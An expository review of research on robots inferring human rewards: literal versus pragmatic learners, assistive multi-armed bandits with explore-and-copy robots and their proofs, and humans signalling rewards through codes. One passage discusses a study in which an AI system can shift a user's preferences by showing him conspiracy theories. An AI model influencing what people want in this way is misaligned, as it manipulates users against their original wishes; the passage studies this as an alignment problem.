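Milli and Dragan used human data from the second experiment in *Showing versus Doing*. Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people online to steer a marker across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points when stepped on, which gave eight possible reward functions. Participants knew which colours were safe.

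One group simply did the task. The other group was told that another person would watch their route, use what they learned on a different grid, and earn points toward the demonstrator's bonus. These teachers crossed a wider variety of safe colours and often went back over them, revisiting squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the first group.

Milli and Dragan gave the routes to a literal robot and a pragmatic one, and counted how often each robot's best guess among the eight reward functions was right. They took the models of H and their parameters from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (2018), by Ho, Littman and colleagues, who had chosen the parameters to produce routes that looked like human ones. In the pedagogic model, H maximizes the points on the grid plus a bonus for increasing a literal robot's belief in the true reward function. Both models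 use the Boltzmann rule.

As the ranking predicts, the literal robot did significantly better with teachers than the pragmatic robot did with people who were just doing the task. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with the teachers, although the theory predicts that the pragmatic robot should do better with them. This difference was not statistically significant. If the literal robot does at least as well as the pragmatic robot with both groups, there is no break-even point, and the engineer should choose the literal robot however many people teach.

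The pragmatic robot did better than the literal robot when simulated teachers followed the pedagogic model exactly, so its trouble came from how real teachers differed from that model. Milli and Dragan suspected that some of them had behaved literally despite the instructions. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the teachers, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the other group. When they simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model 70% of the time, the pragmatic robot's accuracy dropped to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

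They also simulated people who mix the two styles, choosing each action from the pedagogic model with probability α and from the literal model otherwise. With a single α for everyone, the value that best fitted the teachers was 0.5, and the pragmatic robot was still right 97% of the time. When each simulated person had the α that best fitted one real teacher, the robot's accuracy fell to 90% again. Differences between people therefore reduced the pragmatic robot's accuracy more than a uniform mixture of styles did.

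Even so, a pragmatic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. The pragmatic robot also does better in the block game, earning 1.76 to the literal robot's 1.6 when 70% of the humans are pedagogic. Real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways nobody has identified, and Milli and Dragan regard robustness to these departures as the main reason to choose the literal robot.

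This is reasonable evidence for caution about one particular model of teaching, but weaker evidence about pragmatic robots in general, because it comes from one small grid and one set of parameters. The teachers also believed they were teaching a person, who might well look for hidden meaning in a route, so they may not have aimed their demonstrations at a literal learner.

Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of making them expect more teaching. A simple robot may be easier to teach because people can more easily predict what it will learn. Their suggestion fits the cooking simulations by Malik and colleagues, in which the human's teaching mattered far more than whether the robot expected it.

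### Better predictions and worse inferences

Milli and Dragan found that giving the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of teachers did not improve its guesses about the reward. They used the mixture model, which predicted the teachers' actions far better than the literal or pedagogic model alone.

They use a small example to show how this can happen. There are two possible goals, which R considers equally likely, and three possible actions. A data set contains nine observations of a goal and the action that followed:

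| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Goal 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

For goal 1, two models of H both give action 1 a probability of 2/3 and action 2 a probability of 1/3. For goal 2, the first model gives action 2 a probability of 1/3 and action 3 a probability of 2/3, and the second model reverses these probabilities.

The predictive likelihood measures how well a model predicts actions from goals. It is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to the nine observed actions:

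- First model: (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, or about 0.0033.
- Second model: (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵, or about 0.0008.

The first model is four times better by this measure. In fact, it matches the observed frequencies exactly.

The inferential likelihood measures how well a robot using the model recovers goals from actions. It is the product of the probabilities that the robot gives to the true goal after seeing each action. Actions 1 and 3 identify the goal with certainty under both models, so only the three cases of action 2 matter. The first model makes the robot give each goal a probability of 1/2, while the second gives 1/3 to goal 1 and 2/3 to goal 2. The true goal was goal 1 once and goal 2 twice, so the scores are:

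- First model: (1/2)³ = 1/8, or 0.125.
- Second model: 1/3 × (2/3)² = 4/27, or about 0.148.

The model that predicts better therefore infers worse. (The paper prints the last figure as (1/3)(2/3)³, which would reverse the result, but the data give 4/27.)

Bayes' rule shows where the difference comes from:

P(action | goal) = P(goal | action) × P(action) ÷ P(goal)

A model can predict well by accurately estimating P(action), how common each action is overall. But R has already seen the action, so it only needs P(goal | action). In the example, the first model is about 4.7 times better on P(action) and about 1.2 times worse on P(goal | action).

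The example depends on a mistaken prior. Goal 2 accounts for six of the nine observations, but R gives it a probability of one half, and the second model's error happens to compensate for this. If R used the true proportions, the first model would score 0.148 and the second 0.128, so the better predictor would also be better at inference.

The human experiment had no such mismatch, because each participant demonstrated all eight reward functions and the robots considered them equally likely. A more plausible cause there is that a model can become much better at predicting the many details of a route that reveal little about the reward, such as which of two equally short paths someone takes, while getting worse at predicting the few that identify safe colours.

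### Later tests with people

Later experiments are more favourable to pragmatic interpretation. Two of the papers put people in the robot's place, using the same demonstrations. Ho and colleagues showed 464 routes from the grid experiment to new participants, who judged which colours were safe. They told some participants, but not others, that the demonstrator knew someone was watching and was trying to show which colours were safe.

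*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) gives a fuller account. The odds of a correct judgement were 1.5 times higher when the demonstrator had been teaching, and 1.14 times higher when the observer expected teaching. The benefit of expecting teaching did not differ significantly between routes by teachers and routes by other people. By Milli and Dragan's ranking, an ideal observer should gain nothing by expecting teaching from a demonstrator who is not teaching. The human observers may have gained because the instruction made them pay closer attention. Those who received no instruction could also have assumed that the demonstrator was teaching.

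Ho and colleagues report the same general pattern for computer models of a literal and a pragmatic observer. This disagrees with Milli and Dragan's result on the same demonstrations. Ho and colleagues measure success by the probability that the observer gives to the correct answer for each colour, while Milli and Dragan count a guess as right only if it gets all three colours right. Whether or not this difference explains the disagreement, the literal robot's small advantage with teachers looks fragile.

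Ho and colleagues also modelled an observer that is initially unsure whether the demonstrator is teaching, and infers this along with the reward. The observer gave significantly more weight to teaching when the demonstrator was a teacher. A robot may therefore be able to estimate from H's behaviour how likely H is to be teaching, so the engineer would not need to fix that probability in advance.

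*Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) studies how people interpret an assistance system's alerts in a faster setting, a simulated monitoring task. Participants could work out what the system had left unsaid, and they preferred a system that relied on them to do so. This suggests that people readily treat a machine as a cooperative partner, but it does not show that they choose their own actions with the machine's inferences in mind, which is what a pragmatic robot needs.

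The best human evidence for pragmatic robots comes from Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*. They asked 20 university students to teach the rewards on a five-by-five map to two learning algorithms. At each step, the student saw ten arrows, each giving a direction to move from one square, and picked the most helpful. The naive algorithm learned only from the chosen arrow, while the teacher-aware algorithm, a kind of pragmatic robot, also made inferences from the student's rejection of the other nine.

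The teacher-aware algorithm did significantly better on all three measures: the accuracy of the rewards it learned, the accuracy of its policy, and the reward it collected (p < 0.01 for each). It learned less from the students than from a simulated teacher that matched its model, so assuming that people teach helped even though the model was wrong about them to some degree. When the researchers replaced the student with a program that picked arrows at random, the algorithm had no advantage over the naive one, and its results varied much more because it treated arbitrary choices as informative.

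The experiment's design may explain why Yuan and colleagues found a clear benefit where Milli and Dragan found none. The students only had to teach. They could see the algorithm's current estimates and chose from a short list that was also available to the algorithm. Participants in the grid experiment had to reach a goal as well as teach, got no feedback from the learner, and could take any route. Pragmatic interpretation therefore looks much safer when an interface asks people for examples than when a robot watches them do a task. Even for such interfaces, the study did not test the mismatch that most worries Milli and Dragan, because a program that picks arrows at random ignores the reward, whereas a literal human pursues it.

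## The view that the robot should explore for the human and then copy them

A person H who is still finding out what they like may have nothing to teach the robot and no settled preference behind their actions. In that case, deliberate teaching won't work, and the robot can't take H's actions at face value. In the coffee-or-tea example, a robot that copied H on the first day served a drink H had picked at random.

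Chan and colleagues describe a robot for such people that, in some rounds, pulls an arm just so that H can see its reward. These rounds become rarer over time. In all other rounds, R pulls the arm that H has suggested most often so far. R assumes only that H favours the arm with the best record, so it needs no prior over rewards and no detailed model of how H learns.

### Copying an expert

Copying alone is enough if H is an expert. Suppose H suggests arm k with the same probability fₖ in every round, independently of earlier rounds, and suggests the best arm more often than any other. R keeps a count of the suggestions and pulls the arm with the highest count. Chan and colleagues prove that R's expected total regret, however long the game lasts, is at most

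Σ (M − μₖ) ÷ (√f* − √fₖ)²

As before, M is the average reward of the best arm and μₖ the average of arm k. f* is the probability that H suggests the best arm, and the sum runs over the other arms.

R pulls a worse arm k only if its count is at least as high as the best arm's. After t rounds, the probability of this is at most exp(−t(√f* − √fₖ)²), by a standard inequality called a Chernoff bound. Summing this bound over all rounds gives at most 1 ÷ (√f* − √fₖ)² expected pulls of arm k, each of which loses M − μₖ in expected reward.

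If two arms have average rewards of 0.7 and 0.5, and an expert suggests the better one 90% of the time, the denominator is 0.4 and the team loses at most 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5 in total. The expert alone would lose 0.02 a round, which adds up to 0.5 after 25 rounds and keeps growing. If the expert suggests the better arm only 60% of the time, the bound on the team's total loss rises to 9.9.

Someone learning a bandit alone cannot achieve this, because they have to keep trying arms they are unsure about. But R gets a new suggestion from the expert in every round, whichever arm it pulls.

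### Copying a learner too soon

The guarantee no longer holds if H is learning, because H's suggestions then depend on which arms R has pulled. Chan and colleagues prove that the copying rule can fail when H is a greedy learner in a game with one known arm and one unknown arm.

Suppose the known arm is worth 0.5, and the unknown arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. H tries the unknown arm first, and then always suggests the arm with the higher average so far, or the unknown arm if the averages are equal. If H has suggested both arms equally often, R follows the latest suggestion.

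With probability 0.2, the first pull gives a reward of 0. H now thinks the unknown arm is worth 0 and suggests the known arm. Each arm now has one suggestion, so R follows the latest one and pulls the known arm. H learns nothing new about the other arm, so both players stay with the known arm forever, at a loss of 0.3 a round.

R gives H almost no protection against this. A greedy H alone would abandon the better arm if it ever produced more zeros than ones, which happens with probability 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 25%. With the copying robot, the players still get stuck about 21% of the time. R can compensate for some later runs of bad luck, but it cannot correct a bad first pull.

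*Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the same trap in recommender systems. A user who underestimates the best item rejects it, learns nothing more about it, and so rejects it again the next time. Unlike ordinary noise, this error doesn't average out over many rounds.

Chan and colleagues also measured what a robot would infer about the rewards if it mistook a learner for an expert. They simulated five kinds of learner and let the robot watch five choices by each. For three of the five, the robot gave the true rewards a lower probability density after watching than before, so it would have done better to ignore H.

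### Adding exploration

The remedy is for R to keep pulling every arm occasionally, whatever H suggests. R must never stop exploring, but the fraction of rounds it spends exploring must tend to zero.

One schedule that meets both conditions is to explore in rounds whose numbers are perfect squares (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), taking the arms in turn. Exploration then takes up 100 of the first 10,000 rounds (1%) and 1,000 of the first million (0.1%).

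In the example above, R would next explore the unknown arm in round 9. With probability 0.8, the arm gives a reward of 1, which raises H's average for it to 0.5, and H starts to suggest it again. At that point the known arm has eight suggestions and the unknown arm has one. The unknown arm has more suggestions by round 17, and R switches to it. More bad luck could send both players back to the known arm, but later exploratory rounds would give H further chances to correct the mistake.

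The consistency theorem states that a robot of this kind makes the team consistent with any noisily greedy human. The proof has four steps:

1. R pulls every arm infinitely often, because exploration never stops. By the law of large numbers, the average reward H has seen from each arm converges to the arm's true average.
2. If one arm is best, there comes a round after which its observed average is always the highest.
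3. From that round on, H suggests the best arm more often than any other. H made only finitely many suggestions before then, so the best arm's count eventually takes the lead and keeps it.
4. R then pulls the best arm in every round that is not exploratory. Since the share of exploratory rounds tends to zero, so does the average regret per round.

R does the exploration that a greedy human neglects and filters out the random suggestions that an ε-greedy human keeps making. With two arms that have rewards of 0.7 and 0.5, an ε-greedy human with ε = 0.1 eventually identifies the better arm, but still picks the other one 5% of the time and so keeps losing an average of 0.01 per round. With R's help, this loss tends to zero.

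The same robot also works for the expert described earlier, who suggests the best arm most often from the start, so R does not need to know whether H is an expert or a noisily greedy learner. Exploring loses a modest amount of reward when H is an expert. With arms worth 0.7 and 0.5, exploring in the rounds numbered by perfect squares loses 10 over 10,000 rounds, while copying alone loses at most 0.5 in total if the expert is right 90% of the time.

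### How strongly H must favour the leading arm

The third step of the proof depends on how strongly H favours the arm with the best record. Chan and colleagues require H to choose it "strictly most often". This condition is too weak if it only means that the arm is H's most likely suggestion in each round.

Suppose there are two arms, and in round t H suggests the leading arm with probability 1/2 + 1/(t + 1)². H always favours the leading arm, but this preference fades so quickly that it adds up to an expected lead of only about 1.3 suggestions over infinitely many rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, chance alone typically moves the difference between the arms' suggestion counts by about 100. R therefore keeps switching between the arms, and its average regret does not tend to zero.

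Any fixed positive margin between the leading arm and every other arm solves this problem. The margin can even shrink, provided it shrinks slowly. For example, if it falls in proportion to t^(−1/4), the expected lead grows like t^(3/4), which eventually exceeds chance fluctuations of order √t.

Most plausible members of the class meet this condition. An ε-greedy human has a fixed margin. If H applies the Boltzmann rule to the average rewards seen so far, the margin settles at a positive value as those averages converge. The condition excludes someone who gradually stops caring which arm they suggest.

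R can still be slow when the margin is small. With two arms and an H who suggests the better one 55% of the time, the expert bound allows about 200 wrong pulls on average, even if H ranks the arms correctly from the start.

The proof also needs a single best arm. Suppose arms A and B are equally good and arm C is worse. H suggests whichever of A and B is leading 40% of the time, the other 25% of the time, and C 35% of the time. If A and B each lead for half the game, they each get 32.5% of the suggestions. C gets 35%, so R copies the wrong arm. This human satisfies the stated condition, but the guarantee would be restored if a small change to the rewards made A or B strictly better.

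### What the guarantee leaves out

Hadfield-Menell says the team is certain to take the optimal action eventually. This is too strong if it means the team eventually stops making mistakes. The team never stops pulling bad arms to explore, so total regret grows without limit, and only the average regret per round tends to zero.

The theorem also sets no time limit, and Hadfield-Menell notes that the team may take arbitrarily long to settle on the best arm. Suppose two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.51 and 0.50. H needs about 2,500 pulls of an arm before the standard error of its average reward falls to 0.01, the size of the gap. If R has been neglecting one of the arms and explores only in rounds numbered by perfect squares, that takes 25 million rounds. Each wrong pull loses only 0.01 on average, so a long delay need not mean a large loss per round.

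R's count adds a further delay because it weights old and new suggestions equally. If H favours the wrong arm for 1,000 rounds and then favours the right one equally strongly, R won't switch until about round 2,000.

If R explores less often, it gives up less reward while exploring, but H learns more slowly. If R explored only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it would explore just 14 times in 10,000 rounds. The theorem would still hold, but with two arms H might have seen one of them only seven times. The best schedule depends on how far apart the rewards are and how long the game will last, neither of which the theorem accounts for.

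Stronger assumptions about H make a time limit possible. In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2021) study a system that recommends one item at a time and observes only whether the user accepts it. The user keeps a confidence interval for each item's average reward and rejects an item only if another item's interval lies entirely above its own.

The system works in two phases:

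1. It recommends each item until the user rejects it, then moves on to the next, and repeats this cycle until the user has accepted enough recommendations to make their judgements reliable.
2. It recommends the remaining item with the fewest acceptances, and drops an item as soon as the user rejects it. It stops when one item remains.

With the usual confidence interval, the system finds the best item with probability at least 1 − δ after a number of recommendations proportional to 1/δ. The paper proves that no method can improve on this rate. With four items, the first phase takes about 160 acceptances for a 5% risk of error and 1,600 for a 0.5% risk. If the system could see the rewards, the number of recommendations would grow only with log(1/δ).

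The difference arises because the system relies on the user's judgement, and an inexperienced user's confidence intervals are often wrong. The system also needs information about how cautious the user is, because this determines how long the first phase should last. The consistency theorem holds without this information, but it does not bound the time required.

In the 2022 recommender model, the system learns more slowly when the user does. The user chooses between two items in each round, and the system's total regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(1/2+γ). The exponent γ runs from 0 to 1/2 and is higher for users who learn more slowly or choose more erratically. Playing 100 times as many rounds divides the average regret per round by about 10 when γ is close to 0, but only by about 1.6 when γ is 0.4. When γ is 1/2, the user's estimates may not converge, and the average regret may never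 fall.

### Humans outside the class

A win-stay-lose-shift human bases each suggestion only on the last reward, so they are not noisily greedy. If two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, the explore-and-copy robot keeps pulling the worse arm about a third of the time indefinitely.

Let D be the number of times H has suggested the better arm minus the number of times H has suggested the worse one. R pulls the better arm when D is positive and the worse arm when D is negative.

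After R pulls the better arm, H suggests it again with probability 0.3 and the other arm with probability 0.7, so D falls by 0.4 a round on average. After R pulls the worse arm, H suggests it again with probability 0.1 and the better arm with probability 0.9, so D rises by 0.8 a round on average. Whichever arm R pulls, H's suggestions push D back towards zero.

In the long run the rises and falls must balance. If x is the share of rounds in which R pulls the better arm, then

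0.4x = 0.8(1 − x)

so x = 2/3. Exploratory rounds become too rare to change this. The team loses 0.2 in one round out of three, or about 0.067 a round. H alone would pull the worse arm 7/16 of the time and lose 0.0875 a round, so R helps a little but does not make the team consistent.

The result depends on whether the arms pay more than half the time. If one arm pays with probability above 1/2 and the other below, D keeps rising and R settles on the better arm. If both pay more than half the time, H usually repeats whatever R pulls, so R can settle on either arm. In every case, R could do much better by reading H's suggestions as reports on the last reward.

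R also makes mistakes if H consistently misjudges the rewards. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, model people who dislike losses more than they like equal gains and give too much weight to small probabilities. Such a person may keep favouring a safe arm over a risky one that pays more on average. However much R explores, it will end up copying that preference.

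They solve this by letting R see the type of each reward, but not its value, and giving it the correct model of the bias. R estimates the values from H's choices and corrects them for the bias. When the risky arm was better, the team earned 84.1 over 300 rounds, compared with 82.0 for the biased human alone and 100.4 for an unbiased learner. The gain over the biased human was not statistically significant (p = 0.058), even though R knew the exact parameters of the bias. Calling the preference a bias also assumes that H should care only about average reward. If H really values certainty, R should copy the preference.

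### Explore, observe, exploit

In their simulations, Chan and colleagues trained neural networks by trial and error to act as the robot in a 50-round game. They did not test the explore-and-copy robot, but comparing the strategies the networks learned with the one in the proof is useful.

The pattern is clearest in the variant where R decides each round whether to pull an arm itself or let H pull one. R learns from H only when it lets H choose, so observing H uses up rounds that R could spend on the arm it thinks is best. When trained with an ε-greedy learner, R first pulled the arms about equally often, so that H could form an estimate of each. It then watched H pull for a while, and spent the rest of the game pulling the arm it thought was best. When trained with an expert, R skipped the first phase. In the coffee-or-tea example, the best plans for a learner and an expert differ in the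 same way.

The trained robot does most of its exploring at the start because the game is short, so information that arrives late is worth little. In an endless game, this would risk a permanent error. With two arms whose mean rewards are 0.7 and 0.5, a human who has seen five pulls of each will rank them wrongly about 26% of the time, counting half of all ties. If R then always pulls H's favourite, it loses an average of 0.2 a round forever in those cases. The robot in the proof avoids this by continuing to explore, but over 50 rounds its perfect-square schedule includes only seven exploratory pulls, divided among four arms.

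In the standard version, a robot trained to help a win-stay-lose-shift learner cut the learner's regret from about 7.3 to 3.5. The best learner without help, who used the Gittins index, had a regret of 3.2. For scale, a player who always pulled the best arm would earn 40 on average. Robots trained for the three other imperfect strategies also reduced regret, by between 0.6 and 2.4. The Gittins-index learner did 0.7 worse with help, but this was a failure of training, since R could have matched the learner's unaided performance by following each suggestion.

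Every kind of learner except the one who used upper credible limits did worse with a robot trained for an expert than with no robot. This supports designing robots to allow for human learning, at least with simulated humans who follow fixed rules.

### Whether people fit the assumption

Real people explore in different ways. For *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) had 52 people play a six-armed bandit online for 30 pulls at a time. When they played without help, they fell into two groups. One tried many arms early and then concentrated on a few, while the other kept exploring at about the same rate.

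Either group could be noisily greedy. Pandya and colleagues classified people by how widely they spread their choices, which does not show whether those people most often chose the arm with the best record.

The experiment suggests that R needs control over which arm gets pulled. Participants received suggestions from several algorithms but made the final choice themselves. They changed their choice to match the suggestion only about 4% of the time. The suggestions influenced which arms people chose later, but a robot that can only advise cannot guarantee that H will try every arm, which the first step of the proof requires.

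More recent evidence shows how often people need to see options before they can say what they want. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. Of those who asked for examples, 85% could then state a preference, as could 75% of those who asked for an explanation. (These percentages count each feature separately for each person.)

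The same researchers built a shopping test with simulated users whose preferences develop in this way. None of the five language models they tested helped users choose the right item more than 56% of the time in any product category. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 94.3% when it received the full preferences at the start and 27.6% when it had to help the user form them over five turns. Newer models may do better, and the simulated users follow the researchers' own theory of how people form preferences. Still, the gap shows that skill at finding items is not enough. Showing someone an example they did not ask for serves the same purpose as an exploratory pull and costs much less than buying the item.

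### Changing states

In a bandit, pulling an arm doesn't change the state of the world. Chan and colleagues call this a major limitation, because in most tasks the state does change. This limitation affects the theorem in several ways.

First, the best action may depend on the situation, so R can no longer keep one count for each action. Suppose there are 20 situations with four actions each, which gives 80 combinations to explore. The perfect-square schedule provides 100 exploratory rounds in the first 10,000, or just over one per combination, compared with 25 per arm in a four-armed bandit. R also has to wait for a situation to arise before it can explore there, and some situations may never recur.

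Delayed rewards cause a different problem. Someone who wants bread gets nothing from fetching flour until the bread is baked. A greedy human who compares immediate rewards will think that fetching flour is worthless, however often R demonstrates it. The proof works only if H's averages converge to the true value of each action, and immediate rewards may not measure that value.

An exploratory action can also do permanent harm, which is impossible in a bandit because every later round offers the same arms with the same rewards.

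### Changing preferences

The theorem assumes that each arm's average reward stays the same, and the robot can be extremely slow to respond if an average changes. Suppose H is greedy, arm A has an average reward of 0.7 and arm B 0.5, and these averages swap after 10,000 rounds. R explores in rounds whose numbers are perfect squares and has been pulling A in nearly all other rounds.

H's averages still include all the old rewards, so A's average falls slowly from 0.7. B's average rises slowly because H sees B only when R explores. The two averages typically cross at about round 26,000, when H starts to suggest B. By then H has suggested A about 26,000 times, so R doesn't switch until about round 52,000. The team has lost 0.2 in nearly every round since the change.

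R could respond faster to H changing their mind by counting only the most recent suggestions, say the last 100. But if H's suggestions are noisy, the wrong arm will sometimes get the most suggestions in a sample of fixed size, however long the game lasts, so the average regret would no longer tend to zero.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove guarantees for preferences that can change in every round, but they assume that H knows the current preference, R sees the reward, and both follow prescribed algorithms. Over T rounds, total regret against their 63% benchmark grows at about T^(3/4), or √T if the players agree on a code beforehand. Cutting the average regret per round by a factor of ten therefore takes about 10,000 times as many rounds without the code and 100 times as many with it.

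These results also require the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. If the preferences can depend on what the players do, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret tends to zero. In one game where H has two signals for three preferences, an adversary can force an average loss of at least 1/6 per round by choosing a preference on which the players are likely to miscoordinate. Real preferences are unlikely to change in the most damaging way possible, so this is more a limit on what can be guaranteed than a prediction of what will happen with people.

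Exploration can change what H wants, and then it may be unclear which arm is best. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially does not want to see them, but once the system has shown him one, he wants to see more. If the system then does nothing for a round, he returns to his original view.

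The explore-and-copy robot could settle on either policy, depending on which option it explores first. If R starts by showing Bob a conspiracy theory, he asks for another. Bob has now suggested each option once, so R follows his latest suggestion and keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If R starts by doing nothing and first shows him a conspiracy theory in round 4, Bob has already suggested doing nothing four times. R therefore goes back to doing nothing, and Bob returns to his original view.

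In both cases R ends up doing what Bob then wants. Which outcome has less regret depends on whether the original or the altered Bob should judge it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of settling such questions and find problems with all of them. Some reward the system for influencing people in ways they may not want, while others are so restrictive that in many situations they only allow the system to do nothing.

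## The view that the human should signal rewards through a shared code

The explore-and-copy robot treats each suggestion as a request for an arm. But a suggestion can also be evidence of the reward from the last pull, and a robot that uses this evidence can sometimes do as well as if it saw the rewards itself. On this view, the best partner for a robot is a human whose suggestions reveal the most about rewards, even if those suggestions would be poor choices for someone playing alone.

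### Suggestions as reports

The robot, R, knows which arm it pulled last. If a win-stay-lose-shift human, H, suggests that arm again, R can tell that it paid 1, and if H switches, that it paid 0. With two arms, A and B, a game might start like this:

| Round | R's pull in the previous round | H's suggestion now | What R can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | A | A paid 1 |
| 3 | A | B | A paid 0 |
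| 4 | B | A | B paid 0 |
| 5 | A | A | A paid 1 |

When H suggests A in round 4, it means only that B has just failed. R doesn't have to pull the arm H names. It can keep a tally of the results and use any bandit strategy to choose the next arm. By round 5, the tally is two successes in three pulls for A and no successes in one pull for B. Because each report arrives before R's next choice, Chan and colleagues can prove that when rewards are 0 or 1, the team can match the lowest regret possible for a player who sees every reward.

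The improvement can be very large. In the earlier example, where the arms pay 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, a win-stay-lose-shift human alone has a regret of about 875 over 10,000 rounds, and the explore-and-copy robot reduces this to about 670. The regret of the best bandit strategies grows like 1.7 × ln T over T rounds, which is roughly 16 after 10,000 rounds.

The robot that Chan and colleagues trained for this human nearly matched the best unaided learner, with a regret of 3.5 compared with the learner's 3.2. The theorem implies that a perfect robot would have closed the gap, but the trained one gave up on an arm too readily after a single failure.

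H need not follow a sensible strategy. Chan and colleagues also describe a human who suggests arm 0 whenever the last reward was 0 and arm 1 whenever it was 1. R can decode these suggestions just as easily, even though they have nothing to do with which arm is better.

Both codes depend on rewards having only two values. If a pull could give a reward of any whole number from 0 to 10, H could not report the amount just by staying or shifting. With four arms, H could use each arm as a symbol and distinguish up to four reward levels with each suggestion, but the two players would need a more elaborate code.

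### How much the human must convey

Chan and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much H has to convey. They measure this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Suppose there are N arms, each equally likely to be the best, and R picks a wrong arm with probability f. H's suggestions up to that point must then carry at least this much information about which arm is best:

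(1 − f) log₂ N − 1

The proof uses a standard result called Fano's inequality:

1. Before H suggests anything, R's uncertainty about the best arm is log₂ N bits.
2. After the suggestions, R may still be unsure whether its pick is right, which is at most 1 bit of uncertainty. If the pick is wrong, which happens with probability f, R is also unsure which of the other N − 1 arms is best. This adds at most f × log₂(N − 1) bits.
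3. The suggestions must account for the difference, log₂ N − 1 − f log₂(N − 1), which is never less than the bound.

With four arms, log₂ N is 2, so the bound is 1 − 2f. It is weaker than it needs to be because the second step counts the uncertainty about whether R is right as a full bit. If R is right 90% of the time, that uncertainty is only 0.47 bits. The table compares this bound with the one Fano's inequality gives when the exact figure replaces the full bit.

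| Chance that R is wrong | Four arms, bound by Chan and colleagues | Four arms, exact figure | Two arms, exact figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.37 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |

With two arms, the published bound equals −f. Information can't be negative, so the bound places no requirement on H, although R needs some information to do better than chance.

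To keep regret logarithmic, the chance of a wrong pull has to fall roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the round number. The exact version then implies that H must eventually convey nearly all of the log₂ N bits. H can only convey what past rewards have revealed, so R also has to pull each arm often enough. If R always pulls the arm it currently estimates to be best, it will not pull every arm often enough, however clearly H signals.

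Chan and colleagues compared 12 human strategies to test whether information predicts success. For each strategy, they measured the team's regret over the whole game and how much H's first five suggestions revealed about the best arm. Strategies that revealed more tended to have lower regret (correlation −0.82, p < 0.001). Humans who acted less randomly were generally easier to help.

Ten of the 12 strategies were versions of ε-greedy or Thompson sampling with different amounts of randomness, so the 12 are not independent tests. The comparison also included the Gittins-index learner, who is informative but needs no help. The best evidence that information matters in its own right is the win-stay-lose-shift human, who does badly alone but with help does nearly as well as the best learner.

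### Reading the code backwards

The drawback of a code is that R can misread it. Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and arm B with probability 0.3. H uses the reverse code, win-shift-lose-stay, but R assumes win-stay-lose-shift. R therefore records every reward of 1 as 0 and every 0 as 1. In R's records, A succeeds 20% of the time and B 70%, so R settles on B.

| Team | Average reward per round in the long run |
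|---|---|
| R reads H's code correctly | 0.80 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift human alone | 0.69 |
| Random choice | 0.55 |
| Win-shift-lose-stay human alone | 0.44 |
| R reads H's code backwards | 0.30 |

The robot that misreads the human's signals does worse than one that chooses at random, and a better bandit strategy makes it settle on the wrong arm sooner. With one of the best strategies, it pulls the good arm only about 17 times in 10,000 rounds.

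More data will not correct the mistake. A win-shift-lose-stay human whose arms win with probability 0.8 and 0.3 behaves exactly like a win-stay-lose-shift human whose arms win with probability 0.2 and 0.7. If R initially considers both pairs of arms equally likely, nothing H does can reveal that R has the code backwards. H conveys the same amount of information in both cases, so the bound does not protect against this mistake either.

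This risk looks much smaller in Chan and colleagues' test of mismatched models. Their robot trained for win-stay-lose-shift humans gained 3.75 with its intended partner, the largest gain of any pairing, and never lost more than 1.19 with the other five kinds of human. But none of those five used anything like the reverse code. Most learners are somewhat more likely to repeat an arm after a success, so a robot that expects win-stay-lose-shift is at least partly right about them.

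### Whether people follow the code

Real people only partly follow win-stay-lose-shift. Zid, Laurie and colleagues (2026), in *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks*, had 258 people choose repeatedly between two decks of cards whose odds drifted. Participants repeated their choice after 93.3% of wins but switched after only 39.2% of losses, and nobody followed the rule every time. If wins and losses are equally common, someone with these average rates conveys about 0.12 bits per reward, compared with 1 bit for someone who always follows the rule.

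R could still use such signals without knowing the exact rates, as long as H is more likely to stay with an arm after a win than after a loss. A person with these rates would repeat an arm with a mean reward of 0.8 about 87% of the time, and an arm with a mean reward of 0.3 about 71% of the time. R could therefore rank the arms by how often H stays with each one, but it would need about eight times as many pulls to tell these two arms apart as it would if it saw the rewards.

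The ranking would be less reliable if H's choices also depended on earlier rewards, and they probably do. In the model that best fitted the participants' behaviour, a person keeps a running estimate of the current deck's value and switches when it falls below a threshold. A switch then reflects several recent rewards, and R would have to allow for that.

Only 3 of the 258 participants showed the pattern that Zid and colleagues expected from someone who compares the two decks. This weakens the case for the explore-and-copy robot, which relies on H to favour the arm with the best record. A person who judges each arm against a threshold could stay indefinitely with one that meets it, even if another arm is better. The drifting odds may have encouraged participants to judge this way, since old information about the other deck was of little use.

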